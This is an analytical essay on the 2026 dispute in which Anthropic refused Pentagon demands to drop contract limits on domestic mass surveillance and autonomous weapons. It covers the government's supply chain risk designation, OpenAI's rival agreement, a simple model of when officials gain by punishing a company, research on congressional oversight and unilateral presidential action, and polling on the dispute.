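# Can public opinion, legislatures and courts protect AI developers who refuse government demands?

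## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a large language model. Large language models are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse documents and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on their own. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets without a human. President Donald Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic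 Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), a bulletin for government contractors, that no American company appears to have received that label before. Officials had kept it for foreign firms such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky.

### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin heard one of the two lawsuits that grew out of the dispute, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side contests. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic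 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Military users had a looser usage policy than Anthropic's ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example. But the policy always barred mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These two limits existed only as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly what the Pentagon did with the model.

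The surveillance limit is aimed particularly at the analysis of location records, financial information and other large datasets that the military buys commercially, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The weapons limit covers systems that, in the words of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human action. It does not cover the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine.

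In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering commercial AI models to its staff. Pentagon negotiators told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Hegseth then made the clause general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January for the Department of War (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their makers intend.

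According to the court record, the Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025. Some press reports, relayed by the Congressional Research Service, instead trace the demand to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly used Claude in the raid, Anthropic asked about it, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block operations. Since the raid came after the demand, it can at most have hardened the Pentagon's position.

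### From ultimatum to removal order

From 4 December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the name of national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

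Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience accede", but would help the military move to another supplier if necessary. O'Brien reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) that Amodei was not abandoning the talks. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the Pentagon's top research official replied on social media by calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex".

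At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

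Agencies quickly obeyed. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Claude on its platform for offering AI models to other agencies. State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Treasury and Veterans Affairs followed early the next week.

Michael then set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March. Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defence firms. The military was still relying on Claude in its operations in Iran, according to CNBC reporting that The Next Web cites in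 *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026). Michael was also still negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, which later reached opposite results.

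### The government's means of pressure

The mildest measure open to the Pentagon was to stop buying Claude. It could do this without finding that the supplier was dangerous, and nobody in the dispute questioned its right to do so. Amodei called the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative", and in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) the company's lawyers told the appeals court that they had never challenged it. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the case record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could afford the loss. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while in mid-February the company put its revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gives both figures.

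A supply chain risk designation does more damage because it also affects companies that build the supplier's products into their own. The Pentagon made two, under different statutes. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that the global trade in information technology had left military systems open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or for commanding forces, and keep its products out of what other contractors deliver for those systems. The secretary may use this power only to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available,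 and notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence.

Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is similar and also requires the government to consider less intrusive measures. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, except in emergencies, and the Pentagon made this designation effective immediately. According to its brief, Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and the determination behind it only on 19 March. Under this designation, the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

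Trump's government-wide ban followed no comparable procedure. Mortlock and colleagues pointed out that neither his post nor Hegseth's cited any legal authority. Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no control over what other departments buy. The ban took effect because agency heads did what the president told them.

Hegseth's order to contractors also went beyond the statute. Section 3252 concerns products that end up in defence systems, but he had forbidden all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to the military. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that he had no such power. Mortlock and colleagues agreed that the order appeared to exceed the law, but warned contractors that the Pentagon might enforce it informally. The letter of 4 March was narrower than the post and applied only to the use of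 Claude in Pentagon contracts, as Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). The broad version was the greater commercial threat. Anthropic told the court that, if the full set of restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. These are the company's own estimates, but more than a hundred of its business customers had already asked it what the measures meant for them.

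The Defense Production Act would have been harsher still, because it forces a company to work rather than shutting it out, as the other measures do. The act dates from 1950 and lapses unless Congress renews it. When Hegseth made his threat, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) distinguishes the act's routine use, which is to move government orders to the front of a supplier's queue, from its more drastic powers. The president may also require a company to accept a contract, and may allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. Refusing can be a crime. These broader powers are largely untested, and governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean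 War.

Rozenshtein thinks that whether the act's powers would have covered this case depends on whether Claude without the two limits is the same product on new terms or a new product. If the Pentagon only wanted the contract terms deleted, the act's sweeping language on allocation arguably favours the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove built-in safeguards, the government's claim looks much weaker, and whether the order would compel speech is also unsettled. The two limits were purely contractual, so the dispute was closer to the first case, where the government's claim was stronger. Hegseth never invoked the act. Rozenshtein suggests that he may not have needed to, because a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without any court ruling on it. Anthropic, however, did not change its behaviour in response to the threat.

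Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. I would put it somewhat less strongly, whether for or against the government.

An army that depends on a supplier it distrusts has motives both to compel that supplier and to replace it. But threatening both in one meeting, as alternative penalties for the same refusal, is hard to defend.

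### What each side argued

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives", and that Anthropic was trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers have any control over a company's terms of service. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. Still, someone has to interpret a limit in a contract, and an officer in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want a supplier to do it.

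Pentagon officials also said they did not intend the disputed uses. They argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that department policy already restricted fully autonomous weapons, so a commercial contract did not need to repeat either rule.

Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and that mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on making the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble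 these scattered records into a picture of anybody's life, automatically and for the whole population.

So the two sides meant different things by surveillance. If Amodei is right about purchased data, an "any lawful use" term permits much of what the first limit forbids. The Pentagon's assurance about weapons has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that a human can satisfy this by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, provided it notifies the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. Anthropic wanted a promise that would survive a change of policy, while the Pentagon believed a supplier had no right to limit its freedom to change policy within the law.

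### What OpenAI agreed to instead

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But OpenAI accepted the principle Anthropic had rejected, that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes".

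The protections are subject to that principle. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, which as written does not rule out anything existing policy allows. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, under safety systems OpenAI controls and with its own cleared staff involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

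That addition comes close to Anthropic's first limit, and the Pentagon accepted it three days after punishing Anthropic, so the wording itself was probably not intolerable. The remaining difference is one of principle. OpenAI tied its restrictions to existing law, while Michael's memorandum faulted Anthropic for insisting on terms that went beyond the law. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

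Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts but gained customers. On 28 February, the day after the president's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, while users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Downloading an app is free and puts no direct pressure on a president or a defense secretary, so it remains unclear whether public support for a refusal protects the company that makes it.

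## How could popularity protect a company that says no?

However popular a company is, the government can buy from someone else. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. If they all refused, it could still use open-weight models, whose parameters are public. It had already deployed dozens of these, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026). Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and its defenders mostly accept that right too. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*, and Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, both thought simply ending the contract would have been acceptable.

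So public support was never likely to save the contract, but it might have prevented the further punishments: the designations, the ban across other agencies and the order to contractors.

### How disapproval becomes a cost

For public opinion to stop a government from punishing a company, people must first learn that the government is coercing it. Enough of them must disapprove strongly enough to act, for instance by changing their vote or pressing their representative. Somebody with power over the officials must then turn that disapproval into consequences for them. Finally, the officials must foresee those consequences and mind them enough to hold back.

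This chain can break at any point. Much coercion happens in private, and a company that gives in to a quiet threat has little reason to tell anyone. In this case, the public could learn of the orders at once because Trump and Hegseth announced them on social media. But people who dislike the news may still vote on prices or immigration. Political scientists call how much an issue matters to people its salience, and people's answers to pollsters reveal little about it.

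Legislators can pressure officials by holding hearings, withholding money or changing the law. Employees can quit, and allied governments can protest or take their business elsewhere. Customers can reward the company that refused. Schneier on Security suggests that, for Anthropic, the market value of its public stand may well have exceeded that of the lost contracts. That money helps a company keep refusing, but it doesn't pressure officials.

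Judges are supposed to rule on the law whatever the public thinks, so a popular company with a weak case should lose. Popularity can still help indirectly by bringing allies into the case. Wiblin counts two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Microsoft, among those who supported Anthropic's effort to overturn the designation.

The last step depends on whose disapproval officials fear. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that most of Trump's loyal supporters applauded when the Pentagon made an example of Anthropic, although Dean Ball, a Republican who had advised the administration on AI, condemned the move. A president who worries only about those supporters can ignore a lot of anger from everyone else. Early in the dispute, the Council on Foreign Relations described Congress as largely absent and industry leaders as silent. If that was right, few people with any power over the administration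 were putting pressure on it.

### Preventing, limiting and reversing a punishment

Protection can mean that officials never start a punishment, that they make it milder, or that somebody later undoes it.

Popularity would help a company most by deterring officials from punishing it, but this effect is also the hardest to observe, since officials rarely announce a punishment they decided against. Popularity did not prevent Anthropic's punishment in February 2026. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then didn't, which might count as a small success. But he may have preferred the designation, or doubted that the act would work.

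A punishment can also shrink after officials announce it, as Hegseth's order to contractors did within a week. The original order appeared to exceed the statute, so legal limits explain the change at least as well as public anger does.

The officials themselves, a court, Congress or a later administration can reverse the action against the company, but this may happen too late to win back customers who left. Once officials have acted, they also have a new reason not to back down, because doing so would show every other supplier that resistance works.

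### When punishment pays

A simple model brings these considerations together. Officials who care only about costs and benefits will punish a company when

pV + D > K + sA

Here V is the value to them of making the company comply, and p is the chance that punishment achieves this. D is the value of warning other companies. K is the direct cost of punishing, such as replacing the company's software and fighting it in court. A is the political damage to them if the matter becomes salient, and s is the chance that it does.

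In a made-up example, V = 40, p = 0.25, D = 20, K = 10 and A = 50. The expected benefit of punishment to officials is 0.25 × 40 + 20 = 30, and the expected downside is 10 + 50s, where s is the chance they assign to a public row. Officials gain from punishment only if s is below 0.4. If they put s at 0.1, the downside is 15 and they expect a net gain of 15. If they put it at 0.8, the downside is 50 and they expect a net loss of 20.

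The result depends heavily on how much officials value the warning to others. The table changes only D.

| Value of warning other companies (D) | When punishment pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 5 | If s is below 0.1 |
| 20 | If s is below 0.4 |
| 40 | If s is below 0.8 |
| 60 | Always, even if a public row is certain |

Publicity therefore helps the company by raising s. But a very public refusal can also raise D, because punishing a company only warns others that hear about it. If officials believe every AI supplier is watching, they may punish a company because its refusal is famous.

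A stubborn company is in a somewhat better position. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, the blogger Zvi argued that Anthropic could not give in, because it had built its whole brand on preventing the misuse of its AI and its employees actually cared about this. If officials had believed that and set p at zero, punishment would have been worthwhile only if s was below 0.2. They would still have had a motive to punish the company as a warning to others.

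The political damage matters just as much. Suppose a president cares only about voters who already approve of the punishment, so that A falls from 50 to 20. If everything else keeps its original value, the president gains by punishing the company unless a public row is certain.

The same arithmetic shows why reversing a decision is harder than preventing it. If officials had known from the start that the matter would become salient, they would have expected to lose 60 points and gain 30, and would have left the company alone. But if they misjudged this and went ahead, they may already have taken the direct loss and 40 of the 50 points of political loss. Giving up would then spare them only the last 10 points and might forfeit the whole gain of 30, so they would have good reason to continue.

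All this treats the government as a single, calculating decision-maker. It was hardly acting as one in early March, when Michael was still negotiating with the company Hegseth had just designated. The formula also leaves out anger and rivalry, as well as courts, which can end a punishment that officials would otherwise continue.

### How inattentive voters can matter

Officials may fear the public's view of defence procurement even though few people follow it. McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) helps explain why. It compares two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain, then step in. Patrols take a lot of effort, and Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that they earn legislators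 little at elections, whereas an alarm makes headlines. A Congress that appears to be doing nothing may therefore still have some control over agencies, because they know that somebody could raise the alarm.

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold extended the idea to voters, in an argument quoted in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021). He argued that election challengers search a legislator's record for anything they can use, so legislators try to anticipate what inattentive citizens would mind if somebody told them about it. On this view, an issue can restrain politicians before the public pays attention to it. This is why officials in the model must consider s even when hardly anyone has heard of the dispute.

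Cameron and Gordon also explain when alarms fail. People who raise them usually have an interest in the outcome, and those who raise them too often get ignored. Unless voters can check the claim with almost no effort, the accused can dismiss it as fake. Anthropic clearly had an interest in the outcome, but anyone could read the orders against it. The underlying dispute was much harder to check, because voters cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified networks or judge whether a contract term would have hampered an operation.

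Somebody also has to respond to the alarm, and congressional committees can do so by holding hearings. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. One reason may be that they reveal a committee's intentions. In the formal model in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a hearing indicates how likely the committee is to make the effort to pass a bill overruling the agency.

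But legislators often prefer to stay out of such disputes. Kriner (2009) argues that the majority in Congress has partisan reasons not to investigate, although oversight, when it happens, moves public opinion and puts pressure on the president. Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, argues that legislators may willingly hand authority to the president to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. If so, public attention could make Congress less willing to take responsibility for a dispute like Anthropic's.

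### Do voters punish presidents for acting alone?

The best evidence that voters object to presidents bypassing Congress comes from Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*. They asked about 1,700 American adults to judge three invented presidential candidates. One wanted to legalise medical marijuana, one to cut corporate taxes and one to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some people, chosen at random, read that the candidate would "act without Congress". Others read that he would work with Congress to pass a bill, and a control group read nothing about his method. People who read that he would act alone were 5 to 16 percentage points less likely to support him than the control group, depending on the issue. Their approval of how he handled the issue was 11 to 22 points lower.

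The penalty for acting alone was largest among people who shared the candidate's goal. This suggests that some people who want the military to have unrestricted AI might still object to how Trump and Hegseth tried to get it from Anthropic. But the evidence was weakest for sending troops, the issue closest to this dispute. Acting alone on that issue reduced the candidate's support by only three points compared with going through Congress, a difference that could be due to chance.

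In *Unilateral Inaction*, Reeves and Rogowski found that people preferred a president who left things as they were to one who acted alone, even when they agreed with his policy. They were testing the view, held by some scholars, that presidents gain by acting alone. They cite William Howell, who holds that a president who seems not to act suffers great political damage.

Unlike real presidents, though, these candidates belonged to no party. Reeves and Rogowski acknowledge that Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner found largely no effect when they studied reactions to actions presidents had actually taken. Reeves and Rogowski attribute this to presidents avoiding the actions voters would hate most, which leaves only the safe ones to observe. This may well be true, but it is hard to test. PoliSciData concludes instead, in a summary, that Americans may have constitutional qualms but mostly judge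 such actions by party and policy. The surveys that Reeves and Rogowski review also show that support for unilateral power is lowest among people who already disapprove of the president in office. The president has probably lost most of their votes anyway, so their anger adds little to A.

In *The myth of the imperial presidency*, Christenson and Kriner argue that public opinion restrains presidents. They find little evidence that people instinctively recoil from unilateral action, but argue that Congress and the courts can turn them against it. In one of their experiments, reported in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (American Journal of Political Science, 2017), everyone read that President Obama had ordered limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Some also read that members of Congress objected to the policy and to his acting without new legislation. This criticism lowered support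 for the order by about the same amount whether it came from Republicans or Democrats. Congressional criticism also cut support for Obama's airstrikes against the Islamic State, so presidents can lose support this way even on national security.

If they are right, a company that wants protection needs vocal legislators more than it needs good poll numbers. It also needs the luck of facing an unpopular president. Christenson and Kriner (2019), in *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, tracked approval ratings and executive orders over time and found that presidents issue more major orders when their approval rises and fewer when it is low. They tested whether past approval helps predict later orders, which cannot prove that presidents held back out of fear of the public. But the result does suggest that an unpopular president has less room to coerce a company, whatever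 voters think of that company. Christenson and Kriner make an important exception for a president who answers only to a narrow base.

### The argument over AI companies

Wiblin comes closest to making this case for AI developers. In late March 2026, responding to the charge that Anthropic had been naive to pick a fight with the state, he said the company's resistance had turned "something like 90%" of the tech industry, by his own loose estimate, against using the designation in this way. It had also brought in companies that usually keep quiet. He said a court victory could then protect the whole industry from economic coercion. His account relies more on industry and the courts than on voters. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* relies more on voters and argues that the demand for "all lawful uses" runs against American opinion. Its evidence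 is a poll about AI safety rules in general, which is only loosely related to a dispute over military contracts.

Ben Thompson rejects this idea in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison seriously and argues that if AI is going to be that powerful, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival centre of power, which no government will tolerate. In his view, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. In terms of the model, Thompson thinks the value of making AI companies submit will grow so large that no political cost can outweigh it, as in the bottom row of the table.

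Wiblin replies that a government that feared this would act against the whole industry and ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the government punished one company and signed a deal with a competitor. I find this convincing about the government's motives in February 2026, but less reassuring about the future, because Thompson's argument gets stronger as the models become more capable.

Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who shares Hegseth's objection that elected leaders should make these decisions. Luckey adds that even simple-sounding limits leave open what counts as autonomous or defensive. If popularity protects companies, it also protects those whose limits are unwise, as long as they are good at publicity. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* accuses Anthropic of using publicity to try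 to bend the Pentagon to its boardroom's wishes. Cameron and Gordon describe a related danger: when voters can see what politicians do but not the results, politicians have an incentive to do what is popular even if they know it will turn out badly.

Wiblin grants that a government may reasonably prefer suppliers who set no conditions, but he says democracy does not oblige anyone to sell to the state on whatever terms it likes "on pain of destruction". He also says the public wants the restrictions. That point is weaker, because Americans elect a government to run the military rather than running it by opinion poll, but his argument about punishment holds up without it. Luckey argues well that elected officials should be able to choose a different supplier, but it does not follow that they may ruin the one they leave.

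Thompson would rather deal with surveillance through new laws and stronger oversight than rely on an executive's conscience. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, puts his hope in competition among several centres of power and in political norms like the taboo since 1945 on using nuclear weapons. Such a norm would make serious consequences nearly certain for a government that coerced a company, without a new campaign each time. But the norm would have to survive governments that break it and face few consequences. In the June 2026 forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, the writer had seen AI companies' bargaining power with government as one of the main ways AI might go well, but thought this less likely, at least under Trump, after watching the administration act against Anthropic again.

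## Does the public back the refusals, and how firmly?

In the weeks around Anthropic's designation, polls usually found that more Americans sided with the company than with the Pentagon. Large majorities disliked the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. Fewer people thought a company may forbid those uses, and often fewer still opposed forcing a company to allow them or punishing it for refusing. Republicans often sided with the government, and in some polls almost a third of people had no opinion.

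A person can give different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. Someone may want a human to make every decision to kill but think the Pentagon, rather than a supplier, should write that rule. Someone else may think Anthropic was wrong to refuse and still object to the government trying to ruin it. Opinion about the punishment matters most to a company that fears coercion, but pollsters asked about it less often than about autonomous weapons.

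### The polls and who paid for them

The earliest poll is also one of the most detailed. Morning Consult, a commercial pollster, interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The interviews took place the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum and two days before he announced the designation, so people were judging a punishment that had only been threatened. ITIF had no obvious stake in the dispute, but the title of the memo Morning Consult wrote for it, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), reads like advocacy.

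Two groups that do campaign on these issues commissioned polls in early March. Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned *National Tracking Poll* (2026), again from Morning Consult. The group's president and vice president of policy had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026). Demand Progress, which wants Congress to stop the government from combining AI with data bought from brokers, hired Data for Progress (2026). That pollster published its full questions and answers.

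Three other pollsters had no visible interest in the outcome. YouGov (2026) included two questions on military AI in its regular survey for *The Economist*. Change Research, which named no outside sponsor, asked about the dispute directly in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI generally and includes two questions on the military.

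| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February | 1,976 adults |
| Morning Consult for Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults |
| Data for Progress for Demand Progress | 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters |
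| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults |

The polls' stated margins of error range from 2 to 3.4 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is probably larger, because results can also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Quinnipiac phoned random numbers, while most of the others questioned people online. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a firm that blends online panels for market researchers, asked people from several panels whether they supported AI firms working with the government on defence. Support was 22% in one panel and 42% in another, so a gap of three or four points between two polls means very little.

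The campaigners' numbers don't look inflated compared with the others. Demand Progress got one of the narrower results, with 53% against and 39% in favour of compelling AI companies to help the military. The bias is easier to see in what the groups left out of their press releases. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) mentions that 52% of Republicans opposed forcing companies to help analyse citizens' data, but omits that 55% supported forcing them to help with military operations. Its headline also says voters oppose using AI for spying and war, although the questions were about compelling companies. Rocco's release leaves out the question about what the government should do to a company that refuses, which 31% of people could not answer.

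### What people think of the two uses

The biggest majority in ITIF's poll, 79% of adults, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of adults thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, which is essentially Amodei's argument. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% supported researching them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research.

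But people who want a human in charge do not necessarily side with Anthropic. The Pentagon also says it wants human judgment over the use of force, and someone in the 79% could reasonably believe that Directive 3000.09 already provides it. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier could insist on that promise in a contract, which is a much harder question to put to the public.

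People's answers also shift with the wording, even within one survey. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and only 13% opposed a rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to take a life "without a human making the final decision". So at least 16% of the sample accepted autonomous killing without opposing the rule that would prevent it. Some were unsure about the rule, and others may have misread a yes-or-no question that offered "agree" and "disagree" as answers.

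The parties agree about the decision to fire but not about the step before it, selecting targets. Quinnipiac found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. A Republican could support this and still want a human to make the final decision, because a human might approve each target the AI selects.

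In ITIF's poll, 54% of respondents called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% called it necessary for safety. Even Republicans leaned towards "too dangerous", by 45% to 40%. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked more specifically whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 62% said no while 24% said yes.

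### May a company refuse, and may the government punish it?

The table compares the main poll questions about who should prevail. In each pair of numbers, the first is the percentage siding with the company or opposing coercion, and the second is the percentage siding with the government. Where there is only one number, the pollster published only the company's share.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
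|---|---|---|---|
| May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? (ITIF) | 53–29 | 58 | 43 |
| May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI "any way it wants"? (YouGov) | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? (Change Research) | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |
| Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary for national security? (ITIF, people aware of the dispute) | 50–35 | 57 | 39–44 |
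| May the government use emergency laws to force a company to comply? (ITIF) | 45–35 | 57–28 | 29–54 |
| May the government compel unrestricted access for military operations? (Data for Progress) | 53–39 | 67–27 | 36–55 |
| May it compel unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data? (Data for Progress) | 66–29 | 74–23 | 52–40 |

ITIF also asked a more general question, and 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Republicans agreed almost as often as Democrats (65% to 73%). ITIF's press release led with the 67% figure, but it is weak evidence of opinion on the dispute, because respondents did not have to weigh the limits against anything. When the alternative was giving the military full access for the sake of national security, support for the companies was 14 points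 lower overall and 22 points lower among Republicans.

YouGov found less support for companies than ITIF did, partly because 32% of its respondents were unsure. Its question did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons, so people had to decide whether companies may restrict military AI in general, which would tend to lower support for companies. But the alternative it offered was letting the military use AI "any way it wants", which goes further than the Pentagon's request for any lawful use and would tend to raise support. It's therefore hard to tell which poll is closer to what people would think of the real terms.

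Before naming Anthropic, Change Research asked a similar question that offered compromise as an option. In response, 42% said the company should decide, "regardless of what the military wants", 23% wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. One Republican who sided with the military compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids its customers to eat right-handed. Several Trump voters argued that a company that signs a defence contract should not then set conditions, but Anthropic's terms included the two limits from the start, which weakens that argument.

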